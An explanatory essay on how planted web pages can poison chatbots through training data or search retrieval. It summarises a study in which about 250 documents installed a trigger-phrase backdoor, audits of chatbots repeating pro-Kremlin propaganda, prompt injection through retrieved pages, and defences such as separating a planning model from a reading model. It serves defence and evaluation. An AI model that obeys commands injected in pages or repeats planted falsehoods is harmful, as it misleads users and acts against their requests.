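Fake websites can influence a chatbot's answers even if no person reads them. This can happen during training, when a developer's software collects a page, the filters miss it, and the model learns from it. The effect can last until the developer retrains or replaces the model. It can also happen through search, when the chatbot looks up a user's question, copies text from several results into its prompt, and writes an answer from that text. A planted page can affect answers this way within hours, but removing it from the search results stops the effect.

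Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested planting content in training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data containing documents meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted text made up 0.00016% of the training data.

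This result contradicts the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. However, planting a false belief would probably be harder. The trigger phrase was rare, so no clean documents trained the model to respond to it differently, whereas thousands of accurate reports would counteract a lie about a well-known war. The attack should be easier on obscure subjects, which few other pages cover.

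Audits of how chatbots handle Russian propaganda support the same conclusion. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories spread by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish millions of articles. The chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues found in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that four chatbots repeated disinformation in only 5% of answers. NewsGuard's questions included leading ones and requests to write propaganda, which helps explain its higher rate. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that most references to Pravda sites occurred because narrow topics lacked better sources. Both audits are more than a year old, so neither rate describes current chatbots.

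### Weighing sources and separating instructions

A search-based chatbot can give more weight to sources with a record of accuracy, but it also has to recognise when sources copy one another. Anthropic describes how Russian outlets and Telegram channels repeated one another's stories so that each story seemed independently confirmed. If ten pages support a claim but all copied one article, and two pages reject it based on their own reporting, the claim has one independent source for it and two against. The methods for finding coordinated accounts also work on websites, which may share text, timing and hosting.

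Source weighting favours large, established publishers over a local reporter who is the first to uncover something. It also gives whoever sets the weights a great deal of influence. When only weak sources exist, the best answer is often to say so.

Attackers can also use planted pages for prompt injection, which works because a language model receives the user's request and the page's text as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label outside text as data and train the model not to follow commands in it, or screen the page with a classifier. These measures help against careless attackers, but Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they tested.

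A stronger approach is to use software to separate the user's request from the web page's text. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues have one model plan the task from the user's request alone. A second model reads the web page but can't take actions, and ordinary code controls where its output may go. A command in the page then can't add a new step, such as sending an email. This protects the agent's actions, but its summary of a false article may still be false.

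### Two tests for real conditions

A valid measure of manipulation would include both how many people a campaign reaches and how much it changes them, since either number alone can mislead. It would cover behaviour as well as opinion, with a follow-up check months later. It should also include the methods used, because a campaign that changes minds with accurate arguments is not manipulation.

A simple comparison of two groups needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each to detect an effect of *d* standard deviations with the usual 80% probability. For an effect of 0.034, that is nearly 14,000 per group. Velez and colleagues used a smaller sample because they knew participants' earlier views, but their result was still borderline. Their study comes closest to a valid measure, though it covers only one issue and one chatbot. A similar experiment could place invented accounts in the feeds of consenting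 volunteers, on a low-stakes subject, and explain everything to them afterwards.

For chatbots, the result sought is an answer that stays stable when someone plants pages but still changes when the facts do. For *k* planted pages, it would state:

P(answer becomes false) ≤ ε and P(answer accepts a genuine correction) ≥ 1 − δ.

The second condition is essential, because a chatbot that ignored all new information would pass the first. A reasonable target is ε = 1% and δ = 5% with 100 planted pages, against an attacker who knows how the system ranks sources. Testers could use a private copy of the web to avoid polluting the real one. If none of 300 answers became false, that would support the 1% limit with 95% confidence for questions of that kind. Obscure subjects need their own set of 300, because planted pages have the least competition there, and a good overall average could hide those failures.
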